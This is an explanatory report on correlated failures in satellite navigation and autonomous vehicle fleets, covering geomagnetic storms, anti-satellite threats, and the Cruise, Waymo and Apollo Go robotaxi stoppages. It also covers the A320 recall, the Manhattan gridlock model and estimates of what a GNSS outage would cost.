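A geomagnetic storm takes longer to arrive and can last for days. It starts when the Sun throws out a cloud of magnetised gas, which typically needs one to three days to reach the Earth. The cloud disturbs the Earth's magnetic field and drives electric currents through the ionosphere, the layer of the upper atmosphere where sunlight has split some atoms into electrons and ions. GNSS signals must cross this layer, and the electrons delay them. In metres, the delay adds

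error = 40.3 × N / f²

to the measured distance. N is the number of electrons in a column one metre square along the signal's path, and f is the frequency in hertz. On the main GPS frequency, 1,575.42 MHz, a fairly ordinary daytime value of 5 × 10¹⁷ electrons adds about 8 metres. In a strong storm N can reach 2 × 10¹⁸, which adds 32 metres.

Because the delay depends on frequency, a receiver that uses two frequencies can calculate and remove most of it. But a storm also breaks the ionosphere into patches and bubbles. A signal that passes through them flickers, and the receiver may lose track of it on both frequencies. ESA's *Swarm decodes mathematical pattern behind GPS outages* describes research that used more than ten years of data from three European satellites and found that the disturbances came in sudden bursts, which makes them difficult to forecast.

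Storms can damage the satellites too. Fast particles flip bits in computer memory, build up electric charge that later discharges through the electronics, and wear out solar panels. Navigation satellites orbit in or near the outer Van Allen belt, a region of trapped radiation, so their builders protect them against much of this damage.

#### The storm of May 2024

In early May 2024, a large group of sunspots threw out at least five clouds of plasma towards the Earth within a few days. The first arrived on Friday 10 May, around midday in the American Midwest. It led to the first storm since October 2003 to reach G5, the top of the US government's scale for geomagnetic storms. Scientists later named the storm after Jennifer Gannon, a space physicist who died that month.

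The storm hit during one of the busiest weeks of the year for American maize growers, who had planted 36 percent of their crop by 5 May and 49 percent by 12 May. Tractors across the Midwest and Canada lost accurate guidance. Some farmers stopped and waited, and a John Deere dealer with branches in Kansas and Nebraska advised its customers to switch off the affected guidance systems.

A storm that shifts an ordinary GPS position by a few metres can disable a tractor because the tractor relies on corrections from a fixed receiver nearby. That receiver measures the error in each satellite's signal and the tractor subtracts it, which helps only while the signals reaching both pass through much the same ionosphere. In a storm, the electron count can differ sharply over a few kilometres. A difference of 10¹⁶ electrons between the two paths, a fiftieth of the ordinary daytime value above, leaves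 an error of 16 centimetres on the main frequency, far too much for a planter. The better farm receivers use a second frequency to remove most of that error, but they also need an unbroken signal, and the flickering interrupted it.

Farmers who carried on planting also risked having sprayers and harvesters drive over the crop months later, because those machines follow the lines that the planter's guidance software recorded, including any errors. The dealer warned its customers about this as well.

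The worst of the storm was over by the end of the weekend. Attack of the Fanboy describes farm equipment as out of action for days at a time, but the disturbance varied from hour to hour and place to place, so this probably means repeated interruptions over several days. The storm did no lasting damage to the navigation satellites.

#### How likely a Carrington-class storm is

The strongest geomagnetic storm on record, in September 1859, is named after Richard Carrington, the English astronomer who saw the solar flare that preceded it. The storm gave telegraph operators electric shocks. Researchers compare storms by how much they weaken the magnetic field near the equator, measured in nanotesla (nT). The May 2024 storm reached about −410 nT, and the March 1989 storm, the strongest since regular measurements began in 1957, reached −589 nT. Estimates for the 1859 storm start at roughly −850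 nT and extend to much more negative values.

Pete Riley, in *On the probability of occurrence of extreme space weather events* (2012), put the chance of another such storm at about 12 percent per decade, a figure that journalists have repeated ever since. Riley and Jeffrey Love revised it in *Extreme geomagnetic storms* (2017). David Moriña and colleagues arrived at a much lower number in *Probability estimation of a Carrington-like geomagnetic storm* (2019). The right-hand column converts each estimate into an average interval T between storms, with

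P = 1 − e^(−10/T)

| Estimate | Chance in ten years | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| Riley | 12% | 78 years |
| Riley and Love, power law | 10.3% (95% interval 0.9 to 18.7%) | 92 years |
| Riley and Love, lognormal | 3.0% (95% interval 0.6 to 9.0%) | 330 years |
| Moriña and colleagues | 0.46 to 1.88% | 530 to 2,200 years |

The estimates differ mostly because no storm since 1957 has come near −850 nT, so researchers have to extend a curve beyond the data, and the result depends on the curve they choose. In an invented example, storms beyond −300 nT come once in 6 years and storms beyond −600 nT once in 60. Two curves can fit both points exactly and still give different intervals for a storm beyond −850 nT. Under a power law, each doubling of strength makes storms ten times rarer, and the interval is about 190 years. If each additional 300 nT makes them ten times rarer instead, the interval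 is about 410 years.

Riley used a power law. Riley and Love fitted a lognormal curve to the same records and got less than a third of the probability, because a lognormal curve falls faster for the strongest storms. Moriña and colleagues modelled the waiting times between storms and found that the typical wait grows exponentially with storm strength. That resembles the second curve in the example and largely explains why their figure is so low.

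Riley and Love's wide intervals accurately reflect the uncertainty in these estimates. A planner could reasonably assume a few percent per decade, but the records are also consistent with 10 percent or half of one percent. None of these numbers is the chance that GNSS will fail, because much weaker storms can stop GNSS-guided tractors, as happened in 2024.

According to EEJournal's summary, a Carrington-scale storm would probably destroy the electronics of navigation satellites. But in a later report, *Extreme space weather* (2013), the Royal Academy of Engineering expected GNSS to be partly or wholly unusable for one to three days, assuming enough satellites survived. A three-day outage would exceed the holdover of many mobile networks.

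### Attacks on satellites, nuclear explosions and debris

In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its old satellites with a missile, scattering more than 1,500 trackable pieces of debris. RNTF recalls that Russia also threatened to destroy all 32 GPS satellites, and that analysts doubted it could. Their doubt was reasonable, because the target in the test was about 480 kilometres up, while GPS satellites orbit at about 20,200 kilometres. A rocket that coasts up to that height takes about three hours, enough time for the United States to detect it and move the satellite. China launched a rocket in 2013 that some American analysts believe tested a weapon for high orbits, so such an attack may be possible, but no country has demonstrated one.

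An attacker would have to destroy many satellites to disable GPS. The satellites are spread over six orbital planes, and a receiver in the open can usually see eight or more of them but needs only four. Destroying three or four satellites would create gaps in coverage at certain hours and reduce accuracy. Hacking the control centres would be cheaper, and if it succeeded, the result might resemble the GLONASS failure of 2014.

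A nuclear bomb exploded in space is the only weapon that could disable many satellites at once. In July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb, Starfish Prime, 400 kilometres above the Pacific. The Earth's magnetic field trapped electrons from the explosion in a belt of radiation, which over the following months damaged or disabled about a third of the satellites then in low orbit. American officials said in 2024 that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites, which Russia denied.

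High orbits give navigation satellites some protection from the electrons released by a nuclear explosion. The electrons stay trapped on the magnetic field lines where they were released, and the lines that pass low over the tropics never rise as far as the GNSS orbits. An explosion at higher latitudes could reach lines that do. GPS satellites are hardened against nuclear radiation, so they would probably outlast most commercial satellites, but their signals would still have to cross a disturbed ionosphere. EEJournal reports that this could disrupt GNSS for many weeks, longer than any storm has so far.

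Debris is a smaller threat. Most of it orbits below about 1,000 kilometres, and fragments from a collision there do not climb to 20,000. The shell between 19,000 and 24,000 kilometres, which holds the main GNSS orbits, also has about 130 times the volume of the shell between 400 and 1,000 kilometres and contains far fewer objects. However, there is no air at that height to slow fragments down, so those from a breakup there would remain a hazard more or less for ever.

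Nobody can calculate a meaningful yearly probability for these attacks, because they have never happened and depend on political decisions. A state that wants to deny satellite navigation to an enemy for a week can do it far more cheaply with ground transmitters.

### Whether four constellations are independent

A common argument is that GPS, Galileo, GLONASS and BeiDou would hardly ever fail together. Different governments run them, with separate control centres and satellites. If each were unusable for 12 hours in ten years, at random and independently, all four would be down together less than one part in 10¹⁵ of the time.

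Multiplying the probabilities is valid only for failures with separate causes, such as faults inside one system. When Galileo failed in 2019, phones kept working with the other constellations. But suppose that one solar storm in a century blocks all four for two days. All four would then be unavailable about 1/18,000 of the time, more than 100 billion times the figure for independent failures. Almost all the risk of total loss comes from vulnerabilities the constellations share.

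GPS, Galileo and BeiDou all have civil signals centred on 1,575.42 MHz. This lets a cheap receiver pick up all three with one radio, and the providers coordinate so that their signals do not clash, as Inside GNSS's *The Critical Need for Compatibility* explains. The shared frequency also lets one jammer block all three. Clements and colleagues observed that Galileo and BeiDou reception fell together with GPS reception during the bursts from orbit, and by nearly the same amount.

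Frequencies further away were less affected. Clements and colleagues found no such interference on the second and third GPS frequencies. The Russian satellites could also transmit near an older BeiDou frequency, but apparently not on both frequencies at once. GLONASS traditionally broadcasts around 1,602 MHz, outside the band of the main bursts. A jammer can cover the whole range from 1,559 to 1,610 MHz, but only by spreading its power over 51 MHz. The noise at any one frequency is then about ten times weaker than from a jammer that concentrates on 5 MHz, and the range in open terrain is about a third as long. Additional frequencies therefore protect a receiver against jamming better than additional satellites on the same frequency, though neither may help against a powerful military jammer close by.

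Signals from all the satellite navigation systems also pass through the ionosphere. Signals from different parts of the sky cross different patches of it, so a receiver that can use 30 satellites has a better chance of keeping four clear signals than one limited to GPS. The extra satellites help in a moderate storm but do little during a radio burst that covers every frequency or a storm that disturbs the ionosphere across the whole sky.

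Receivers can also fail, and one chip and one piece of software usually process all four satellite systems. GPS traditionally counts weeks with a ten-bit number, which returns to zero after 1,024 weeks. When it reset on 6 April 2019, the satellites kept working normally, but some older equipment calculated a date almost 20 years too early, and New York City's municipal wireless network broke down for days. Two months later, a software error in one model of aircraft receiver led airlines to cancel hundreds of flights. Additional satellite systems would not have helped if the faulty software had crashed before it could use them.

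Some vehicles cannot use satellite constellations other than GPS. Most airliners still navigate with receivers that regulators have certified for GPS alone, so a GPS fault leaves them with no satellite navigation, even if Galileo is working.

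## How one fault stops many vehicles at once

The cars in a robotaxi fleet run the same software, usually follow the same stored map and depend on one company's servers and control room. One update can therefore correct every car, but one fault can also stop a hundred of them in the same evening. Fleets have already stopped in this way in San Francisco and in Wuhan, China. Loss of satellite navigation did not cause the San Francisco stoppages, and nothing published suggests that it was the cause in Wuhan, although no official cause has been given there yet.

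### The beta-factor model

Suppose a company runs 1,000 cars, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping on a given day and needing rescue. On average, one car stops each day. If the stoppages are independent, ten or more cars would stop on the same day only about once in 25,000 years, so a few recovery crews would be enough.

Now suppose that a tenth of each car's chance comes from a shared cause, such as a server failure, that stops all the cars together. Each car then has a daily chance of 0.0009 of stopping for its own reasons and 0.0001 of stopping with all the others:

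average stops per day = 1,000 × 0.0009 + 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.9 + 0.1 = 1

The average is still one stopped car a day, but the whole fleet now stops at the same time once in 10,000 days, or about once in 27 years. A regulator who studied one year of the company's records would have less than a 4 percent chance of finding such a stop.

Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model. Beta (β) is the share of a component's failure probability that comes from causes it has in common with the others, here 0.1. Karl Fleming developed the model in the 1970s for nuclear power stations, where it explains why a backup pump helps less than one would expect. If each pump fails with probability p, the chance that both fail is roughly

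βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 0.001 and β = 0.1, that is about one in 10,000. If the pumps failed independently, it would be one in a million. Nearly all the risk comes from the first term, so a third identical pump would barely reduce it.

In the model, a larger fleet of 100,000 cars with the same p and β still stops completely once in 27 years, but all 100,000 cars need rescue that day. If the company divided the cars into ten groups with nothing in common, some group would stop every two or three years, and two groups would hardly ever stop together.

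The result depends heavily on β, which nobody knows for robotaxis. The whole fleet would stop about once every 270 years if β is 0.01, and about once every five and a half years if it is 0.5. Engineers can estimate β for pumps and valves from decades of records, but robotaxi companies have operated for only a few years and change their software constantly.

In the model, a fault also stops either every vehicle or none, whereas a real shared fault often stops only part of a fleet. The risk is the same every day, although power cuts and storms tend to stop vehicles when the roads are already disrupted. The model also doesn't cover where the vehicles stand after they stop, how long they stay there, or whether the first stranded cars cause problems for the rest. These omissions mattered a great deal in the San Francisco blackout of 2025, because the cars had not broken down.

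### Cruise in San Francisco

Cruise had the first well-documented fleet failures. WIRED reported in July 2022, citing internal documents, that Cruise had lost contact with its entire fleet for about 20 minutes on the evening of 18 May, while the cars sat in the street. Staff could not see where the cars were, speak to the passengers, or guide stopped cars to the side of the road.

On the night of 28 June, nearly 60 cars lost contact with a Cruise server and stopped around the city over a period of about 90 minutes. Several stopped together near the junction of Gough and Fulton streets and blocked traffic for a couple of hours, until employees came and moved them by hand.

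Cruise's remote staff, the backup for a stuck car, used the same connection as the car, so one fault disabled both.

A similar stoppage occurred in August 2023, when about ten Cruise cars halted in the North Beach district. The company blamed the crowd at a music festival several miles away for overloading the mobile network. By then, according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, city officials had recorded dozens of unexpected stops by automated vehicles.

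### Waymo in the San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and the traffic lights there went dark. Waymo stated in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi services, that 829 of its vehicles drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm.

The cars were designed to treat a junction with a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles go in the order they arrive. But in some cases a car also sent a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it could proceed, and it waited at the junction until somebody answered. The answer usually comes quickly, but during the blackout many cars sent requests at about the same time.

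Waymo later said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a "concentrated spike" in requests had delayed the answers and added to the congestion. Videos showed robotaxis stuck at junctions with their hazard lights on, according to a Reuters analysis carried by the Cyprus Mail. Waymo acknowledged at a city hearing that the surge in requests also slowed its telephone line for emergency services, according to *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, by San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA). A police officer calling to report a stalled car could therefore be left waiting because so many other cars had stalled.

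#### How remote assistance overloads

As a hypothetical example, suppose that Waymo's usual 70 assistants are on duty and that each request takes 30 seconds. They can clear 140 requests a minute. If 800 cars each send a request every two minutes, the assistants receive 400 a minute, nearly three times as many as they can handle.

The queue does not grow for ever, because a car that is waiting for an answer does not send another request. It settles at a level that one can calculate. Suppose that each car drives for two minutes between getting an answer and asking again. The staff answer 140 cars a minute, so each of the 800 cars gets an answer once every

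800 / 140 ≈ 5.7 minutes

Of those 5.7 minutes, the car spends 2 driving, about 3.2 waiting in the queue and 0.5 getting help from an assistant. So at any moment, about 280 cars are moving and 520 are stopped, most of them at junctions. Eliminating the queue would require more than twice as many assistants.

A small increase in demand can have a large effect near the limit. If the cars drove for ten minutes between requests, they would send fewer than 80 requests a minute and almost none would queue. At five minutes, they would send about 145 a minute and a queue would begin to form. A company that watches its average waiting time gets very little warning before this happens.

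The real figures for 20 December do not fit the illustration well. Seven thousand crossings over the eleven hours covered by the filing come to about 11 a minute. Even if every crossing had produced a request, five or six assistants could have kept up at 30 seconds each. At that average rate, each answer would have had to take more than six minutes to occupy 70 people. The requests may have been bunched into a much shorter period, the answers may have taken far longer than usual, cars may have sent repeated requests at the same junction, or only some of the staff may have been able to take these requests. Waymo's phrase "concentrated spike" suggests bunching but does not rule out the other explanations.

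#### Getting the cars off the road

Waymo ended the stoppage by withdrawing the fleet. It told the cars to pull over and park so that it could return them to its depots "in waves", according to a company statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that Daniel Lurie, the city's mayor, said he phoned Waymo's chief executive after hearing that robotaxis were blocking emergency vehicles, and that the company then complied with his request to clear the roads. Police and firefighters had to deal with some of the cars themselves. Service resumed a day later.

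Mayor Lurie's call was a human override of a whole fleet, and it seems to have worked. But it depended on his reaching the right person, and he asked for a direct line for the next emergency. California's electronic orders to close an area do the same thing more dependably.

It is hard to say how many cars stalled. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo gave no total at a CPUC conference in January. Its representative Jack Stoddard acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles. Waymo later shared data on the stoppages with the city. In comments to the CPUC, SFMTA, the city's transport agency, cited these data and three reported events in which automated vehicles directly affected the fire department's response, but said the city's own records could not give a complete picture. The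 figure of 829 vehicles counts those exposed to the blackout, and presumably fewer stalled for any length of time.

#### What Waymo changed

Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, who studies the safety of automated vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that he saw no software failure in the cars themselves but an "operational management failure". That is partly fair, since the cars stopped and asked for confirmation as their designers intended, but the designers had also chosen when a car should ask. Waymo said it had established its confirmation checks during early deployment and was now adapting them to a larger fleet. The same rule that had worked for a hundred cars became a hazard when one blackout affected several hundred.

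After the blackout, Waymo began to send its fleet a software update that gives the cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". In the illustration above, this lengthens the time between requests, which is the easiest way to shrink the queue, but it also means that a human checks fewer crossings. That matters very little if the software handles dark junctions well, but if it has a weakness there, more cars will now make the resulting mistakes without a human checking.

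The update also deals with only one cause. An earthquake might cut the power, damage the mobile network and put rubble in the road, so cars would need help for several new reasons and have fewer ways to get it. Widespread jamming of satellite signals could have a similar effect if it made many cars' position estimates unreliable at the same time. Koopman called the blackout "a shot across the bow" and wanted regulators to require proof that companies could handle an earthquake. Mary Cummings, now at George Mason University, argued that the federal government should regulate remote operations and ensure there are backups for a catastrophic failure. Both thought companies should have to meet additional requirements once their fleets pass a certain size. The queue supports this view, because good performance with a small fleet is weak evidence of what will happen when ten times as many cars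 request help at once.

### Apollo Go in Wuhan

The largest recorded failure of a robotaxi fleet took place in Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026, when cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, stalled. *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption* (Zhang, 2026) reports that police began to receive calls at about 8:57 pm. Videos showed cars standing on main roads and elevated highways with their hazard lights flashing.

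A traffic police officer quoted in The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* said at least 100 cars stopped. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* puts the city's Apollo Go fleet at more than 1,000, so the fault apparently stopped about a tenth of it. Some of the others were probably parked at the time. Police reported no injuries, though other vehicles rear-ended some of the stationary robotaxis.

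Passengers could open the doors, but many were afraid to get out in fast traffic. A man surnamed Lu was stuck for nearly two hours on the Third Ring Road, with lorries passing on both sides. In City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*, he said the car's emergency call kept disconnecting. He reached customer service on another number and was promised a specialist, but none came. He then called the police, and officers arrived with an Apollo Go driver at about 11 pm. A woman surnamed Zhou waited an hour and a half on an elevated road before passing traffic police rescued her, and the company charged her the full fare.

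One passenger, however, pressed the emergency button and got an answer within about 15 seconds. The member of staff blamed a network fault and let him leave, according to FintecDaily (2026), a Chinese financial news site citing an earlier press report. He may have got through quickly because he called before the call centre had more callers than it could serve.

In San Francisco, a waiting car could move once an assistant answered it, but at least some of the cars in Wuhan needed a person to come to them. If ten crews each need 20 minutes to reach a car and move it, clearing 100 cars takes 200 minutes, and clearing 1,000 takes about 33 hours. These figures are invented, but they show why somebody could wait two hours when a failure affected only a tenth of the fleet.

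#### The missing explanation

Based on a preliminary investigation, Wuhan's police attributed the stoppage to a "system failure". On 2 April an official of the city's transport bureau said the findings and corrective measures would be made public. FintecDaily reports that by early September Baidu had not disclosed the specific cause or what it had changed. In the robotaxi section of its third-quarter results in November, Baidu (2026) credited the fleet with an "outstanding safety record" and did not mention Wuhan.

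The most likely explanation is a broken connection between the cars and Baidu's servers. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought this more likely than a failure of the driving software. An automated message in Lu's car also gave a "network issue" as the cause. Phoenix Tech, the technology section of a Chinese news portal, states as fact that the cars lost contact with the cloud platform and made their programmed minimal-risk stop, but it cites no investigation.

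If that is right, the cars' sensors and steering may have been working properly when they stopped. A complete loss of the servers should have stopped every car in service, but nobody has said whether it did. A fault in only some of the servers, or in the link to part of the city, would fit the numbers better.

Apollo Go had experienced shared faults before. In July 2024 several of its cars stopped in Wuhan's streets and caused a jam, and in August the company suspended service because of a fault in its map. A map fault can give every car that uses the map the same wrong information about a street, however good the cars' sensors are.

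#### The halt on new permits

China responded by restricting the whole industry. The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, states that three government agencies called a meeting in April with officials from the cities involved and asked local governments to review their safety arrangements. The authorities also stopped issuing new permits, so companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, begin new test projects or expand to another city. Services already running elsewhere could continue. Reuters could not immediately verify the halt, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*.

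The review ended in late June, and permits gradually resumed in some cities. The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026) reports that one of the first went to the company Momenta for trials in Shenzhen. Apollo Go's cars reappeared in Wuhan in July, some with safety drivers. On 3 August, Phoenix Tech reported that customers could hail the cars again in three districts, about four months after the failure. FintecDaily describes the restart as limited to suburban areas with lighter traffic, and in one of the districts users found that no car accepted their orders.

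One evening's fault removed Apollo Go from its largest Chinese market for four months and delayed uninvolved competitors. In a sense this was a second correlated failure, with the regulator as the shared cause. The regulator's response was a reasonable precaution while nobody knew whether other fleets had the same weakness. But if investigators established the cause of the fault, keeping it secret has prevented those competitors from checking their own systems for it.

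The mandatory Chinese standard whose drafting ended on 16 June addresses the suspected weakness. According to *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑* (王, 2026), a commentary on the stoppage, an automated driving system may use remote assistance but must not depend on it to drive. If the link is unstable or remote help fails, the car must handle the situation itself, for instance by making a safe stop. This would rule out a car that simply freezes, but it might not prevent another jam on an elevated road with no shoulder.

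Apollo Go also revised its passenger terms on 18 August. By ordering a ride, customers now accept network failure, interrupted communications, hacking and power cuts as known risks. This may help Baidu in a dispute with a passenger, but drivers stuck behind a stalled robotaxi have not agreed to those terms.

### The Airbus A320 recall

Aviation also had a case of a shared fault in November 2025, and it went much better. On 30 October, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down without a command from the pilots. The autopilot stayed on and the aircraft lost only a little height, but the crew diverted to Tampa and at least 15 people needed hospital treatment.

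Airbus traced the event to a computer that controls the elevators and ailerons, the tail and wing surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. It concluded that intense radiation from the Sun could corrupt data in that computer when it ran a recent software version. Some space weather specialists doubted that the Sun was the cause, because it had been fairly quiet that day, and suggested a cosmic ray from further away. The remedy was the same either way. On 28 November Airbus asked airlines to act on about 6,000 aircraft, more than half of the A320 family in service, and the European regulator ordered them to do so before the next ordinary flight.

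For most of the aircraft, engineers only had to reload the previous software version, which took two or three hours. Some older ones needed new hardware. Airlines cancelled or delayed flights over the weekend. Avianca of Colombia, which said the recall affected more than 70 percent of its fleet, stopped selling tickets for several days. By 1 December, Airbus had fewer than 100 aircraft left to correct.

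The 6,000 aircraft shared a weakness, but a stray particle strikes one computer at a time, so there was never much danger that they would all pitch down together. The recall affected all of them at once, but the regulator could choose a time when each aircraft was on the ground, and hundreds of maintenance teams could work in parallel. In Wuhan, no one could choose when the fault occurred, the vehicles were in traffic, and one company had to retrieve them all.

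The beta-factor model would treat a shared defect and a shared trigger alike, although they require different precautions. If vehicles share a defect but each meets its trigger separately, as with the A320, the first failure warns the operator, who may have time to fix the others. A server failure or a jammer stops the vehicles at nearly the same time, so the operator gets no such warning.

### How many stalled cars would block Manhattan

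A hundred stationary cars can close a few roads, but stopping traffic across a whole city takes many more. In *Cyberphysical risks of hacked internet-connected vehicles*, Skanda Vivek and colleagues (2019) estimated how many by imagining an attack that disables many internet-connected cars at once. The calculation doesn't depend on the cause, so it applies equally to a faulty update.

They started with a single road. On a road with several lanes, one stalled car leaves room to pass, and traffic stops completely only where stalled cars happen to block every lane at nearly the same point. A simplified version of the calculation divides a street into car-length slots. If each slot holds a stalled car with probability q, and the street has n lanes and m rows of slots, then

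P(street blocked) = 1 − (1 − qⁿ)ᵐ

In dense traffic, about half the slots might hold a car. If a fifth of the cars stall, q is 0.1. A block with ten rows then has a 65 percent chance of being blocked if it has one lane, 10 percent if it has two and 1 percent if it has three. If only a tenth of the cars stall, the chance for two lanes falls to 2.5 percent, so halving the number of stalled cars cuts the chance of a blockage there by about three quarters.

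Vivek and colleagues then applied their own, more detailed version to Manhattan's street map and removed the blocked streets. Physicists use percolation theory to study how many links a network can lose before it breaks into separate pieces. A very large square grid breaks up when about half its links are gone. Manhattan is roughly a grid, and its long, narrow cross streets are easier to block than its wide avenues.

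They calculated that if 20 percent of all cars stalled at rush hour, Manhattan's streets would split into small, disconnected areas. A driver might still get around a few blocks but could not cross the city. If 10 percent stalled, traffic would still move, but too slowly for emergency vehicles to get through quickly.

These percentages refer to all the cars on the road, not to a robotaxi company's fleet. If robotaxis made up 2 percent of the traffic and every one of them stopped, the city would stay far below the threshold. A fault that disabled one popular make of privately owned car could bring the city much closer to it.

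The model assumes that the cars stall at random places, all at once, and stay there. It leaves out crashes, the queues that build up behind each blockage and the way drivers react, so traffic in a real city might stop with fewer stalled cars. It also leaves out people pushing cars aside, driving onto the pavement or calling a tow truck, which would help keep traffic moving. The assumption of random locations matters most for robotaxis. During the San Francisco blackout, cars stopped at junctions, where one vehicle can obstruct two streets. In Wuhan, some stopped on elevated highways, where there are few other ways round. Stalls in either place would cause more disruption per car than stalls at random places, so the 20 percent figure is better evidence about when a whole city stops than about when a district does.

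Vivek and colleagues suggested dividing connected cars among separate networks to limit how many one intrusion could reach. If 40 percent of the cars in a city were connected and each of ten networks served an equal share, an attack on one network would stop at most 4 percent of the city's cars. Like splitting a fleet into groups, this should work against a hacked server, a bad update or a faulty map, but it does not help when something the groups share fails, such as satellite signals or a mobile network. Ten companies with ten different programs may all buy their mobile service from the same two or three operators.

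## How much harm a large outage would do

A hundred stalled robotaxis can jam part of a city for an evening. Losing satellite navigation across a whole country for several days would affect ports, farms, ambulances and delivery companies at the same time. Some experts expect this to be a disaster for transport, while others expect transport to slow down and adapt.

### Disaster or delay

The Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation (RNTF), which campaigns for backups to GPS, argues more often than anyone else that a large outage would be a disaster. Its president, Dana Goward, proposed that the National PNT Advisory Board (2022), which advises the US government, find that GPS is a "single point of failure". RNTF's *The next major threat to the things you use every day* (2026) shares a British newspaper article that lists ambulances, flights, cash machines and taxi apps among the services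 at risk.

The argument depends on how many things would go wrong at once. A strike or a snowstorm usually hits one industry or one region, and others can help. A national loss of GNSS would leave fewer of them able to help. Parolini, in *GNSS The Hidden Load Bearer*, counts 14 of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors in the United States as dependent on GPS, and puts the loss from a major, sustained outage at $10 billion to $20 billion a day. Backups may also work less well than their owners expect. EEJournal describes trials that blocked a ship's GPS. The crew knew in advance but still wasted time trying to fix the equipment before going back to older methods.

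The best evidence for adaptation comes from places that have lost GPS. *Analyzing a More Resilient National Positioning, Navigation, and Timing Capability* (Mason, Bonomo and colleagues, 2021), a RAND study for the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), describes several cases. North Korea jammed GPS around the South Korean port of Incheon for six days from 31 March 2016, and interference was reported on 1,007 aircraft, 715 ships and 1,786 mobile base stations. Phone networks had no major disruption, and the port handled more containers that April than in any earlier month. The port may have had a few slow days and made up the work later in the month, which would also be a form of adaptation.

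London Economics' *Flying blind* (2024) examined GNSS disruption at two major American airports and found no significant difference in delays, diversions or cancellations from the week before. Ship traffic in the Strait of Hormuz likewise fell very little during jamming in 2026.

All these cases were regional, so the affected area could still rely on places with working GPS. Pilots, captains and drivers were also there to adapt. The cases are good evidence that today's transport can cope with local jamming, but weak evidence about a national outage and weaker still about vehicles with nobody on board.

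### The main cost estimates

The best-known estimate is that losing GPS would cost the United States about $1 billion a day. It comes from *Economic Benefits of the Global Positioning System (GPS)* (O'Connor, Gallaher and colleagues, 2019), a study by the research institute RTI International for the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Department of Commerce chose the scenario of a 30-day outage, which the researchers thought unlikely. They assumed that other satellite navigation systems would fail too, consulted nearly 200 experts and studied ten industries separately.

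Mobile networks account for about a third of the total. Ports lose an average of $224 million a day and commercial vehicle fleets $138 million. Losses in ports and mobile networks start low and grow as containers pile up and clocks drift. Farming loses about $41 million a day averaged over the year but about $500 million a day in the planting season, so an outage in April or May could cost 50% more overall.

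The $1 billion estimate is not obviously too low, although Goward objects, as Parolini reports, that it is less than 1.7 percent of what the US economy produces in a day. In 2011 EEJournal cited a European Commission estimate that 6 to 7 percent of the EU's output depended on satellite navigation. Dependent businesses could still do much of their work without it. If a quarter of that output stopped, the loss would be about 1.6 percent of the EU's total. Parolini's higher figure scales up the cost of one disaster in Texas, apparently the blackout of February 2021. A blackout is a poor comparison because it takes away heat and light, and O'Connor and colleagues thought a major failure of the electricity system unlikely even after 30 days without GPS.

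The British government's estimate is much higher relative to the size of the country. *The economic impact on the UK of a disruption to GNSS* (Flytkjær and Sabri, 2023) puts the loss at £1.42 billion for a one-day outage and £7.64 billion for seven days. It was written in 2021 with economic data from 2019, and PortNews was still quoting its shipping figures in October 2026.

| Sector | Loss over seven days | Share of total |
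|---|---|---|
| Emergency services | £3,534 million | 46% |
| Roads | £1,660 million | 22% |
| Ports | £1,309 million | 17% |
| Agriculture | £224 million | 3% |
| Shipping | £183 million | 2% |
| Rail | £140 million | 2% |
| Fishing | £8 million | 0.1% |
| Aviation | £4 million | 0.1% |
| Finance | None, because of backup clocks | 0% |
| Other, mostly surveying | £583 million | 8% |

The British loss per person is about seven times the American loss. Much of the difference comes from emergency services and ordinary traffic. Without GNSS, call handlers take longer to locate callers, ambulances take longer to arrive, and drivers who get lost slow the traffic behind them. Mason and colleagues doubt the traffic estimate. The 2017 edition of the British study assumed an 18 percent delay for all road users, yet about half of American car trips end at home or at work, and few people need directions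 to either. The newer edition estimated that the loss from road navigation would be about 16 percent lower, because more drivers now use smartphones, which can also find their position using mobile masts and Wi-Fi.

Most of the British loss would be in "utility", meaning benefits such as saved time, rather than in output. GeoConnexion reports that the 2017 edition put the loss from a five-day outage at £5.2 billion, of which £3.5 billion was utility and £1.7 billion was output. Estimates of the loss to consumers could vary twelvefold depending on which question researchers ask. When O'Connor and colleagues surveyed Americans, people would pay an average of $8.11 a month for turn-by-turn directions but wanted $98.35 to give them up for a month.

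Mason and colleagues estimate the national loss at $785 million to $1,318 million a day, close to RTI's figure, despite their reputation for showing that an outage would cost little. Their summary gives a much lower figure of tens to hundreds of millions of dollars a day, after allowing for existing backups and adaptation. They also argue that any one backup system would prevent only part of the loss. Part of the dispute is therefore about how much of the harm a government could prevent, rather than how large the harm is. Inside GNSS's *Washington View* notes that the study ran counter to other recent government reports and that the US Department of Transportation distanced itself from it.

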